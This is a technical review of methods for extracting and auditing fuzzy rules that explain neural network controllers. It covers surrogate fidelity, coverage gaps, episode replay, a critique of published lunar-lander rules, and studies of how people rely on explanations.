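The leg sensors may also have caused trouble. They are either on or off, so their readings don't vary within a cluster of mid-air states. The researchers who distilled a lander controller in 2022 found that such inputs produced degenerate fuzzy sets and made the rules worse, and they got their best results by leaving the sensors out.

A third possible explanation is gaps between the triangles, where no rule applies, but these can't be the whole explanation because bell curves leave no gaps and did no better. The researchers' coverage score wouldn't reliably detect gaps. For each measurement, it takes the highest membership degree that any rule gives, then averages over measurements and states. If one rule covers "low and slow" and another covers "high and fast", neither fires for a lander that is low and fast. That state still gets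 a perfect coverage score, because the first rule covers the lander's height and the second covers its speed.

Araballi and colleagues don't report two numbers that would help decide between these explanations. If the 16 rules also match only about 81% of the actions they were trained on, they haven't overfitted. And if a single linear formula for the whole flight matches nearly as many actions as four rules do, the network is close to linear in these states and the "four dominant modes" come from asking for four clusters.

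### Exact copies that give different reasons

Even perfect fidelity doesn't pick out one set of rules. Take a tank controller that opens the valve by 4 percentage points for every degree below target, up to 10 degrees. Two rules with evenly overlapping triangles reproduce it exactly:

- IF the temperature is near the target THEN open the valve 0%.
- IF the temperature is about 10 degrees low THEN open the valve 40%.

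Three rules also reproduce the controller if someone adds "IF the temperature is about 5 degrees low THEN open the valve 20%" and narrows the other triangles to make room. At 5 degrees below target, both copies open the valve 20%. The two-rule copy's trace shows equal weight on a closed valve and a 40% opening, while the three-rule copy's trace shows all the weight on the new rule. Neither trace describes what the controller did, which was to multiply 5 by 4.

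The lander's four-rule and eight-rule copies both match more than 95% of the network's actions, but they divide the states differently, so an auditor would attribute the same burst of thrust to a different rule in each copy. The fidelity scores can't establish either rule as the reason. Statements that hold in every accurate copy are safer. In the tank example, both copies open the valve further as the liquid gets colder, and an auditor can check that the original controller does too by running it with a lower temperature reading.

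### Why agreement in visited states is weak evidence

A copy can also agree with the original in every recorded state while relying on different measurements. Suppose a network sets the steam valve from a flow meter, and the logs also contain the pump current, which rises and falls with the flow. A copy that uses only the current would match every recorded action. But an operator reading its rules would think that a seizing pump bearing could affect the valve setting by changing the current, when this network doesn't use the current. If the network used the current and the copy used the flow, the operator would miss a real risk from the bearing.

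*Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* (2025) describes a method that could run into this problem before any rule exists. It ranks the inputs with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's output among its inputs, and then searches for fuzzy rules that use only the top few. Its developers, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, note that correlated inputs can make these rankings misleading. If the ranking drops the flow meter and keeps the current, no later step can bring the flow meter back. The remedy is to query the network with states in which the flow meter and the current disagree, even if the plant has never produced such a state.

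A second problem comes from states the controller rarely visits. A well-trained network keeps the lander upright, so recordings of it contain few steep tilts. A copy can match 98% of the recorded actions and still be wrong about steep tilts, where someone investigating an accident would want an explanation.

A third problem arises when the copy's errors feed back through the plant. Suppose a pole's lean grows by 10% per time step if left alone, and a controller takes off 12% of the current lean at each step, so the lean shrinks by 2% per step. A copy that takes off only 9% accounts for 94% of the variation in the controller's output, if leans to either side are equally common. But when the copy controls the pole, the lean grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps, a lean of 1 degree shrinks to 0.13 degrees with the controller but grows to 2.7 degrees with the copy.

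The 2022 researchers dealt with this by letting the copy act during its own training. The copy chose each action, apart from occasional random ones, and the original network supplied its own output for that state. The copy therefore learned what to do in the states that its own mistakes led to. The originals were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward from each available action and take the action with the highest estimate.

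The resulting rule sets are small. Two rules were enough to balance a pole on a cart, and two were enough for MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A simulated lander needed four rules to match the network's reward in about half of 50 runs, and six to do so more consistently.

In the MountainCar copy, training gave so little weight to the car's position that the researchers removed it from the rules, so the copy decides from velocity alone. It also never coasts, although not pushing is one of the three available actions. Yet it earns as much reward as the network. The researchers point out that pushing in the direction of travel works, so the rules describe a good way to drive the car, but they don't show that the network drives it that way. If the network ever coasts, the copy must choose a different action there, and the reward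 doesn't reveal how often that happens. Testing whether the network uses position would require changing the position reading and checking whether the network's choice changes.

### Fitting the whole run

Yin and colleagues include the behaviour of the closed loop in the training. They solve the plant's equations twice from the same starting state, once with the original controller and once with the copy, and adjust the copy to reduce the difference between the two runs. This requires a model of the plant, which not every user will have.

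They tested the method on a pendulum balanced on a cart, using nine rules about the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. Training for a particular starting state began with 2,000 rounds on states near it. Another 500 rounds added states from the whole range, and the final 50 compared complete runs. The table shows average errors over 50 starting states, both for this method and for a copy trained once for the whole range. The controller's forces reach tens of thousands, so even the largest force error is relatively small.

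| Training | Error in force near the start | Error in angle over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range only | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Nearby states | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Nearby states, then whole range added | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| The same, then complete runs compared | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Training the copy on states near the starting state made it about 20 times more accurate there, but in a run it followed the original slightly less closely than the crude copy trained on the whole range. Adding training states from the whole range then made the local errors larger but the run about seven times more accurate. The pendulum moves away from its starting state on the way to upright, so accuracy near the start is a poor guide to the rest of the run. A low prediction error is therefore not enough reason to trust a copy that hasn't been run in the loop.

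Araballi and colleagues also compared complete flights using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one recording in time to fit the other before adding up the differences. The distance averaged 1.05 for the 16 triangular rules and 0.55 for the small network. But stretching time can hide delays, and a lander that fires its engine late may crash. Araballi and colleagues don't report the distance for the four-rule copy, or whether any of the copies landed safely.

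Even if a copy and the original controller produce identical runs, they may choose their actions for different reasons. For example, as long as the pump is healthy, a copy that reads the pump current would keep the tank at the same temperature as a controller that reads the flow, whatever the starting temperature.

Yin and colleagues also change the rules before showing them to users. They replace each rule's linear conclusion with the average output of the whole copy over the sampled states, weighted by the rule's firing share. This is sensible for surrogate rules because it describes what the copy does around those states and avoids conclusions that make sense only in combination. It also makes the number after THEN depend on the choice of sampled states.

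Their "salience" values, which are meant to show how each measurement influences the action, are riskier. A measurement's salience is the average of its slopes in the rules, weighted by firing share. This leaves out the effect of weight shifting between rules. Rules P and Q both have a slope of 1, so the salience at $x = 0.5$ would be +1, although the action there falls by 4 per unit of $x$. Changing the input slightly and running the original controller would give the right sign.

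### A robot and an imaginary engineer

In their second test, Yin and colleagues explained a network that steers a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, around three obstacles to a target. The network receives 14 numbers and sets the speeds of the two wheels. The explanation uses five quantities that are easier for people to understand: the distance and angle to the target, the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, and the robot's speed. The explanation predicts the absolute difference between the wheel commands, so it indicates how sharply the robot turns but not whether it turns left or right.

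On four maps, the fuzzy copies accounted for 74 to 80% of the variation in sharpness, compared with 24 to 29% for LIME, a common method that fits one linear formula around each state. The fuzzy method also scored highest on faithfulness, which was measured as the correlation between a method's importance values and the estimated effect of each quantity. Its averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for SHAP. None of the methods did well on a test of whether they ranked the quantities in the right order of importance. They all scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and a random order would score about 0.5.

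These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Yin and colleagues estimated the effects instead of computing them with the robot's network. The five quantities don't determine the network's 14 inputs, so a changed distance or angle has no single network output. They estimated one by kernel regression, which averages the outputs recorded in similar situations. A high score therefore means that an explanation agrees with this smoothed estimate.

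The paper also describes "simulated user experiments". These are written scenarios in which an imaginary engineer asks questions and the explanations answer them, and the paper reports no human participants. In one scenario the robot suddenly turns sharply, and the engineer learns from the rules that a smaller angle to the obstacle "consistently" leads to a sharper turn. The nine rules for this part of the journey don't support that. Small angles mean that something is almost straight ahead, and the table gives the sharpness of the turn:

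| Angle to target | Small angle to obstacle | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.290 |
| Medium | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Large | 0.246 | 0.195 | 0.217 |

Only the middle row follows the pattern. A real engineer might have noticed this or accepted the summary, but we can't tell which from a scripted one.

The engineer also concludes that the robot turned because of the obstacle. But the target lay roughly behind the obstacle, and the copy learned from states along that part of the path, so the angles to the target and the obstacle probably changed together. Their salience values are almost equal, at 0.074 and 0.071. To separate their effects, someone could move only the target in the simulation and see how the network controls the wheels.

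### Matching actions and earning reward

Another way to score extracted rules is to run them as the controller. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, after converting plain-language explanations into rules. Their method sorts each measurement into levels such as "low" and "high", finds the combinations that often go with each action and writes them out using a template. They also tried three language models for the writing, but the models left out part of the information. When several actions share a condition, the rules choose the action that the network took most often under it.

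The researchers applied this to a network that tilts mobile phone antennas in a simulation, where the highest possible reward is 1 per step. The network earned 0.554. Rules that matched 70% of its choices earned 0.544, and more detailed rules that matched 80% earned 0.505. The differences are small, but they show that rules can match more of the network's choices and still earn less reward.

For pole balancing the gap was much wider. In one comparison the rules matched about 73% of the network's actions on average but earned only about 17% of the highest reward recorded for that task. Terra and colleagues attribute the low reward to a few mistakes in critical states. The percentage of matched actions gives a mistake made when the pole is about to fall the same weight as one made when it is safely upright.

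Reward measures how well the rules can do the job, while fidelity measures how well they describe the network. The less detailed antenna rules control better than the more detailed ones but describe the network less accurately. Someone checking an explanation therefore needs the fidelity score, along with a list of the states where the rules and the network disagree and what would have happened in each.

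### Extracting a law that is already known

With a neural network, nobody has the right answer to compare the rules with. An auditor can get round this by first using the same extraction method on a controller whose law is known. The most common industrial type is the PID controller, which adds up three terms:

$$u = k_p\, e + k_i \int e\, dt + k_d\, \dot e.$$

Here $e$ is the error, meaning the distance from the target value, the integral is the error accumulated over time, and $\dot e$ is the error's rate of change. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* gives the settings for an underwater robot. For sideways motion they are $k_p = 0.9$, $k_i = 0.05$ and $k_d = 0.6$, with limits of ±1 on both the accumulated error and the output. A test could go as follows:

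1. Compute the controller's output for many combinations of the three inputs, chosen so that the inputs vary independently.
2. Extract rules with the same method and settings that are to explain the neural network.
3. Away from the limits, nudge each input and check whether the copy responds with slopes of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.6.
4. Repeat the extraction with recordings from normal running, with one input hidden, and with an irrelevant input added, such as the previous action.

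This controller follows a single formula between its limits. If an extraction with four rules produces four different strategies, the differences come from the extraction method. Repeating the extraction with 16 rules would also show whether the lander's drop in fidelity comes from the fitting, since both extractions should recover the same formula.

With the accumulated error hidden, a copy could still get a high fidelity score. That term never contributes more than 0.05 to an output that runs from −1 to 1, so the copy could match the controller closely in every state and still lack one of the control law's three terms. The omission would matter over a long run because that term removes small, lasting errors.

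The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as recovering the law. The same robot's hand-designed fuzzy controller is a less suitable test for fuzzy extraction than it looks, because each of its 25 conclusions equals the scaled error plus the scaled rate of change, cut off at ±1. Its triangles overlap evenly, so the controller computes a plain sum over much of its range. An extraction that returned the single rule "output the error plus its rate" would describe the behaviour there perfectly but recover none of the original rules. Rules extracted from behaviour can show what function a controller computes but not how it is built, because different constructions can compute the same function.

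Yin and colleagues' pendulum could be used for a similar check, since its controller is itself fuzzy and its rules could be compared with the extracted ones. A method that fails on such controllers shouldn't be used on a network. Passing is less conclusive, because a PID law is about the easiest controller for rules with linear conclusions to imitate. A harder test could use a controller that switches between two known formulas at a known speed.

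### Using the rules as the controller

Native rules avoid the question of fidelity. In *SMOSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025) repeat the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that an explanation fitted afterwards describes only an approximation, which people can't rely on when the stakes are high. The copy is usually simpler than the original, so it may have to use a different strategy, as the MountainCar rules may have done. Vincze and colleagues add that small differences between the two can grow during a run, and that observers may wrongly conclude that a controller chose the right action for the right reason.

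Their own controller consists of eight linear formulas and a linear selector that picks one formula at each step. Reinforcement learning trains the formulas and the selector together. The selected formula computes the action by itself, with no averaging across formulas.

Interpretable controllers are usually said to perform worse, but whether they do depends on the task and the method. Vincze and colleagues tested theirs on six simulated robots against a neural network of roughly 70,000 to 77,000 numbers, trained by the same algorithm. Their controller uses between 108 and 672 numbers for any one decision. Its average reward was 7% higher than the network's for a one-legged hopper, but 3% lower for a two-legged walker, 34% lower for a swimming robot, and 38% lower for both a four-legged robot and a running robot. On the swimming task, however, an earlier interpretable method, which evolves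 small programs, reached about 280, while the best neural network in the comparison reached 93.

Ou and colleagues say that their fuzzy rules for Atari games do not reduce performance. The rules' conditions apply to abstract features that a neural network extracts from each screen. Another trained network draws a picture of each condition to show people what it means. The controller uses the rules themselves, but the pictures are approximations, and the researchers acknowledge that the pictures make up most of the explanation. Vincze and colleagues similarly fit decision trees to their selector to make it easier to read. Anyone who relies on those trees also has to check how closely they match the selector.

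Native formulas can still be hard to understand. One of the eight formulas for a robot arm that has to touch a target mostly pushes the arm away from the target. Vincze and colleagues suggest that this "likely builds momentum" for later steps. The formula did produce the action, but their explanation of its purpose is a guess, which they could test by removing the formula and running the task again.

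If an extracted copy performs well enough, an operator can also replace the original controller with it, as Terra and colleagues propose. For the antennas, this would reduce the reward by about 2%. The rules would then choose the actions themselves, so it would no longer matter that they match only 70% of the network's choices. Surrogates are still necessary when nobody can replace the controller, either because it belongs to someone else or because no readable version performs well enough. They are also necessary for questions about what the old controller has already done.

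## Auditing a controller with rule traces

An auditor usually starts with a log of states and actions, a list of rules, and someone's assurance that the rules explain the log. Checking that assurance takes six steps:

1. Establish whether the rules are native, by tracing the command to the valve or motor back through the program. This catches surrogate rules that someone has presented as the controller itself, which is an easy mistake because both kinds look the same in print.
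2. List everything outside the rules that affects the action: sensor processing, memory, action limits and safety overrides. This catches actions that people credit to a rule although something else produced them.
3. Read the whole rule base. This catches a dangerous rule before it fires for the first time.
4. Search for states that no rule covers. This catches actions that depend on a programming detail and that no rule explains.
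5. Change inputs and rules, and recompute the action. This catches rules that made no difference, rules whose text gives the wrong direction, and reliance on the wrong measurement.
6. Replay whole episodes. This catches rules that fired only because of what the controller did earlier.

The order of the steps matters because deleting rules in step 5 is pointless if step 1 would have shown that they don't control anything. Changing a reading can also move the state into a gap that step 4 should have found.

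### What the trace leaves out

Sensor processing is easy to overlook because the log may contain only the processed values. Suppose a filter averages the tank's thermometer readings over the last five minutes. If the tank has been warming at a steady 0.9 °C per minute, the average is 2.25 °C below the liquid's current temperature. When the liquid is at 75.5 °C, the rules receive 73.25 °C and open the valve to 54.6% instead of 50%. The trace is correct for the value the rules received, but that value is lower than the tank's actual temperature.

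Different actions for the same readings at different times suggest that the controller has memory. An auditor can find limits and overrides by comparing the rules' output with the command that reached the valve. If a safety switch closes the valve at high pressure, the trace may explain a 50% opening even though the valve was closed.

Reading the whole rule base matters most for rare states. If a tank hasn't overheated all year, the rule for overheating won't appear in any of that year's traces. If training has set that rule's conclusion to "open the valve 60%", an auditor will discover this only by reading the inactive rules.

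Conflicts between rules are also easier to find in the full list. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) reports that widely used tools for learning ordinary rules, whose conditions are either true or false, produce redundant rules and rules that overlap but contradict each other. Fuzzy rules overlap by design, and the controller averages their outputs, which can produce a bad action when the rules conflict. If one rule steers a robot left around an obstacle and another steers it right, averaging them with equal weight sends the robot straight towards the obstacle.

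### A gap that a coverage score misses

The coverage score that Araballi and colleagues use for the lander takes each of the $D$ measurements separately:

$$\text{coverage}(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_i \mu_{i,d}(x_d).$$

Their 16 triangular rules averaged 0.933, and they concluded that the rules don't depend on unsafe extrapolation. But the highest degrees can come from different rules, as in this tank controller with just two:

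- IF the tank is cold AND its temperature is steady THEN open the valve 80%.
- IF the tank is near the target AND warming fast THEN open the valve 10%.

"Cold" rises from 0 at 2 degrees below target to 1 at 8 degrees below, and "near the target" falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. "Warming fast" rises from 0 at 0.5 degrees per minute to 1 at 1.5, while "steady" falls from 1 to 0.

| State of the tank | Coverage score | First rule's firing strength | Second rule's firing strength |
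|---|---|---|---|
| 9 degrees below, steady | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 degree below, warming by 2 degrees per minute | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 degrees below, warming by 2 degrees per minute | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 degree below, steady | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage is perfect in all four states, but no rule applies in the last two. The TSK formula then divides zero by zero. Depending on the program, the controller might stop with an error, close the valve or repeat its last action, so the auditor has to check the code to find out which.

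With bell-shaped membership functions, the formula gives an output for every input, even one that no rule covers well. Such a gap shows up only as very low firing strengths, so a trace that records just each rule's share of the total doesn't reveal it.

A better score is the highest firing strength of any complete rule, $\max_i \prod_d \mu_{i,d}(x_d)$. It never exceeds the coverage score, because a product of degrees is no larger than any one of them. In the table it would be 1, 1, 0 and 0.

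The lander's rules could easily have such gaps. Each triangle extends 1.5 standard deviations on either side of its cluster's centre. If the six measurements other than the leg sensors were independent and normally distributed within a cluster, each would fall inside its triangle 87% of the time, but all six would fall inside together only 42% of the time. Neighbouring rules may cover some of the remaining states, but the published score doesn't measure how many.

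A designer can rule out gaps by writing a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) use this design in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* to predict how many flights a jet engine has left. The degrees for each input add up to 1, so the firing strengths of all the combinations also add up to 1, and some rule always applies. But the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so one complete rule base for 13 sensors with three sets each would need $3^{13}$ = 1,594,323 rules. Henry and colleagues instead connect many small rule bases in a tree, which takes 411 rules. Even then, if a combination never occurred in training, the data did little to determine its rule's conclusion.

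### Replaying an episode

Deleting a rule or slightly changing an input tests a single action in a given state, even if the controller's earlier actions caused that state.

Suppose a tank holds its temperature when its valve is 50% open. Each 10 percentage points above that warms the liquid by 1 degree per minute, and each 10 points below cools it by 1 degree per minute. The controller sets the valve once a minute using three rules: open it 80% when the tank is cold, 50% when it is on target and 20% when it is hot. The tank counts as fully "cold" when it is at least 1 degree below target and fully "hot" when it is at least 1 degree above.

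If the tank starts 2 degrees too cold, the valve opens to 80% and the liquid warms by 3 degrees. It is now 1 degree too hot, so the valve closes to 20% and the liquid cools by 3 degrees, back to where it started. This cycle repeats indefinitely. Every second minute, the rule for a hot tank has all the weight in the trace. Changing that rule's conclusion changes the action, so the rule passes a test of that single moment.

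If we change the conclusion of the rule for a cold tank from 80% to 70% and replay the episode, the liquid warms by 2 degrees, reaches the target and stays there. The rule for a hot tank never fires. In the original episode, it fired only because the rule for a cold tank had made the temperature overshoot a minute earlier.

Such a replay needs a model of the plant, the same initial memory contents and the same disturbances, such as the inflow of cold liquid. Recomputing each action from the logged states would miss the overshoot, because the log would still contain the hot states.

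### Four printed rules for a lunar lander

Araballi and colleagues expect auditors to use their rules to check a lander for unsafe behaviour, and report finding none in the extracted rules. They print example rules from the 16-rule copy and explain each in words, so readers can audit the wording. The rules are surrogates for the neural network, so a faulty rule wouldn't show that the network itself flies badly.

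The next step is to find out what the simulator does with a command. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Lunar Lander*, the main engine is off for values below 0 and runs at 50 to 100% power for values from 0 to 1. The side boosters don't fire between −0.5 and 0.5. Values above 0.5 fire the "right booster", but this name doesn't make clear which way the lander is pushed. In the simulator's code, *lunar_lander.py*, a positive value pushes an upright lander to the right and a negative one to the left. The code also limits commands to between −1 and 1. This code is from an earlier version of the simulator than the one in the experiment, but the documentation's list of later changes doesn't mention the engines.

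The last column of this table shows what each printed action would do if the simulator received it directly and the lander were upright:

| Rule and its situation | Main engine | Side boosters | The researchers' reading | Effect in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: left of the pad, drifting left | 0.36 | +0.71 | Moderate upward thrust, strong rightward correction | Main engine at 68%, push to the right at 71% |
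| 3: far left, high up, rising | 0.41 | −1.74 | Strong upward thrust, aggressive rightward correction | Main engine at 70.5%, push to the left at full power |
| 10: tilted | −0.37 | +0.02 | Main engine nearly off, minimal side thrust | All engines off |
| 14: nearly centred, drifting left | 0.20 | −0.08 | Gentle upward thrust, small rightward correction | Main engine at 60%, no side thrust |

The researchers describe +0.71 (rule 1), −1.74 (rule 3) and −0.08 (rule 14) all as rightward corrections. The first two values are large enough to fire a booster but have opposite signs, so they can't both push the lander to the right. According to the simulator's code, only rule 1 fits its description. The value in rule 3 is also outside the permitted range, and the value in rule 14 is too small to fire a booster. The descriptions of the main engine are imprecise too, since "moderate" and "strong" differ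 by only 2.5 percentage points of power.

Rule 10 may be unsafe. It shuts off the main engine, and its only printed condition is the tilt, so as printed it would also apply to a tilted lander that is low and fast. Araballi and colleagues give a rule that shuts off thrust when the lander is low and fast as an example of one that an expert would reject.

However, the printed condition can't be complete. The method computes firing strength from eight membership degrees, one for each measurement, but rule 10 mentions only one measurement, rule 14 mentions two and rule 3 mentions three. If the missing part of rule 10 restricts it to high altitude, the rule may be harmless. An auditor would need the centres and widths of all eight sets to check this.

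The conclusions are also incomplete. The method fits a linear formula for each output, but the rules contain only constants. These could be the formulas' intercepts (their values when every measurement is zero) or their values at the centre of each rule. Rule 3's constant, −1.74, is more likely to be an intercept. The regression doesn't penalise the intercept, so at the average state, weighted by firing strength, the formula returns the average recorded action, weighted the same way. If the recorded actions stayed between −1 and 1, that average can't be −1.74.

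If −1.74 is an intercept, the researchers' reading of rule 3 could still be right. For example, with a slope of 0.8 per unit of height, the side value at the rule's centre, a height of 3.04, would be −1.74 + 0.8 × 3.04 = +0.69, which pushes to the right. The description would then be correct, but the printed −1.74 would be misleading because readers can't see the slope.

The heights in the rules are puzzling. Rules 1 and 3 have centres at 1.98 and 3.04, but in the code the lander starts at about 1.41, and the documented range ends at 2.5. The code allows the lander to climb to 3.04, but a descending lander has little reason to. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the measurements before clustering them, although they don't say so. "X is negative" might then mean left of the average recorded position, so a lander with negative X could be to the right of the pad.

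Even with complete rules, the lander's response would depend on the average of their conclusions. If rule 1 had a share of 0.6 and rule 14 a share of 0.4, the side value would be 0.426 − 0.032 = 0.394, too small to fire a booster. Rule 14, described as a small correction to the right, would have switched off rule 1's push to the right. The response also depends on when the program applies a limit. With equal shares, rules 1 and 3 average −0.515, which just fires the booster that pushes left. If the program cut each conclusion off at ±1 before averaging, the result would be −0.145 and neither booster would fire.

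The audit therefore shows that the printed numbers contradict their descriptions or fail to support them. It can't show which way the complete copy pushes the lander without the unpublished slopes, set widths and any rescaling. Finding out what the network does would require running it in those states.

### Whether readers notice mistakes

Finding these problems required comparing the rules with the simulator's documentation and code. Someone who read only the rules and their descriptions could easily accept the rules. Experiments on simpler models suggest that showing people how a model works doesn't reliably help them catch its errors.

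Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The researchers varied whether the formula used two or eight measurements and whether people could see the formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly the same predictions.

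Each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, so the formula greatly overpriced a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers measured how far people moved away from that prediction:

| Experiment | People | Change in design | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
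| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

People who saw the two-measurement formula were the best at predicting its output but were worse at correcting its mistake. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-measurement version, although following it exactly would have made their estimates more accurate.

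Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because pointing out the oddity removed the disadvantage. They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until they want to see it. For a fuzzy controller, a low maximum firing strength could trigger such a warning. But the participants were members of the public estimating apartment prices, so the effect may differ in size for engineers reading rules.

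Several rules in a trace may recommend similar actions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to that kind of agreement. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's output for each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed.

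People followed the advice more when they saw that the sources agreed, although agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. Explanations in words improved accuracy, but mainly by making people follow the advice more often. When an adviser is right three times out of four, following it more often raises accuracy even if people get no better at spotting errors. Agreement among active rules may be just as misleading, since one faulty data set can produce all of them.

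Other studies also distinguish following good advice from rejecting bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people who saw wrong AI suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none, whether or not the suggestions included written reasoning. When wrong suggestions came without reasoning, experienced tutors made mistakes in 66% of cases and other participants in 75.5%. In one of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, and adding an explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

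Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. This result is more encouraging for rule traces, because an auditor can check them for inconsistencies, such as two opposite signs with the same description.

Asking readers to state a rule is a poor test of whether they can use it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a comparison between people who saw only correct explanations and people for whom 85% of explanations were correct. In the first group, 14 people stated the AI's rule correctly, and 12 of them could predict at least 80% of its outputs. In the second group, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but only eight of them could predict that many.

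### When a language model words the explanation

Some systems add another step between the controller and the reader. Yin and colleagues give their extracted rules and salience values to a language model, which writes a report and answers questions. A report that describes the rules and values accurately still repeats any errors in them. If a salience value has the wrong sign because weight shifts between rules, the report will describe the wrong direction.

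Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, measured both kinds of error. Conventional detectors classify the cause of an odd sensor reading as the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data. A language model then puts the result into words for plant operators. A program checks that the text names the detected cause, uses only numbers found in the evidence and recommends a suitable check. If the text fails, the operator sees a standard template instead.

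Four small language models produced 1,300 explanations of 260 incidents, and 1,296 passed a check against the evidence. Klymenko then rated 50 of the accepted texts by hand and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The other four misdescribed the fault, for example by calling a noisy signal a biased one. Two texts said that a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, when that was the time between the first alarm and the decision. The number passed the check because it occurred in the evidence.

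The detectors chose the wrong cause in 26 of the incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated it, as the checks required. With the same evidence, the language models chose the right cause in only 47 to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. This supports using the language model only to word the explanations.

Automatic checks can go further than matching numbers. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires the stated contributions to add up to the stated result and each to have the right sign. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) checks an explanation of a mathematical formula by turning the text back into a formula and measuring how far the two formulas' outputs differ. An auditor could similarly give the written explanation to a colleague who hasn't seen the rules, ask what the controller would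 do in a dozen states, and compare the answers with the controller's actions.

An explanation can look acceptable even when the decisions it explains are not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

### Testing a policy without rules

An auditor can also skip the rules and test the controller directly. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. Their neural network controls a plant with three 30-kilowatt air compressors and about 5 cubic metres of storage, which supplies a tool factory. They trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulation they built from two weeks of measurements.

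The researchers first held the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand for air from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, the network commanded more air as demand rose, as an engineer would expect. The response was smooth with one compressor but rose in steps with three, which they interpret as more compressors switching on. The test also included pressures above the plant's 8-bar limit, which a log of normal operation shouldn't contain.

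They then calculated how strongly the output responded to a small change in each input, averaged over 800 random states. Pressure had the strongest effect in every configuration. A second method, SHAP, also ranked pressure first but sometimes differed on the other inputs. With three compressors and a single forecast value, the forecast's score relative to pressure was 0.99 under one method and 0.54 under the other.

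These tests run on the network that chooses the actions, so there is no surrogate whose fidelity needs checking. They answer the controller question for the states tested, but they don't give a compact description that someone could read in advance. The sensitivity scores average absolute values, so they show how strongly the network responds but not in which direction, which the sweeps do show.

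Memory is harder to audit because the network carries information from one moment to the next, and a sweep over fixed states doesn't show how its response depends on what happened before. Bezold and colleagues partly address this by tracking the SHAP values through artificial sequences of changing pressure and demand. An auditor could check for memory more directly by giving the network the same state after different histories and comparing the outputs.

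On one representative day of recorded demand, the simulated controller used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing one and stayed below 8 bar. One day is weak evidence that it will save energy all year, and the researchers leave tests over more days to future work. The network's plausible response to pressure is still good evidence that it learned something sensible.

The two kinds of audit work well together. An auditor can use the rules to choose which states to test, since the action may change abruptly at rule borders and where rules disagree. Sweeps through those states then show whether the action does change abruptly.

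### What a sound rule audit establishes

For native rules, the six steps establish which rules computed each logged action, how far each one moved it, and what else affected the result. They also show how the controller would respond to other readings. For a small rule base, some of these findings can cover every possible state, because the arithmetic allows a proof:

- **Range.** With constant conclusions, the action is an average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest conclusions of the active rules. While only rules A, B and C are active, the tank's valve can't open less than 40% or more than 80%.
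- **Coverage.** If the degrees for each input add up to 1 everywhere and every combination has a rule, there are no gaps.
- **Direction.** Suppose the rules also have constant conclusions and triangles that overlap only in pairs, and the controller multiplies the degrees. If no conclusion falls from one set to the next along an input, then raising that input never lowers the action.

For a controller with two inputs and 25 rules, the proof of direction takes only 40 comparisons between neighbouring conclusions. The proof doesn't work for bell curves of different widths, because a wide curve can regain weight on the far side of a narrow one. With linear conclusions, the slopes and the shifting weights both matter, so an auditor would need a more general method. Araballi and colleagues suggest SMT solvers, programs that search for a state that breaks a requirement and, if there is none, can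 prove it.

Henry and colleagues build such guarantees into their engine model. Its upper levels combine damage scores for the engine's parts so that more estimated damage never increases the predicted remaining life. If any part's damage score reaches its maximum, the predicted remaining life is zero. Henry and colleagues designed the rules to allow formal verification but haven't carried it out.

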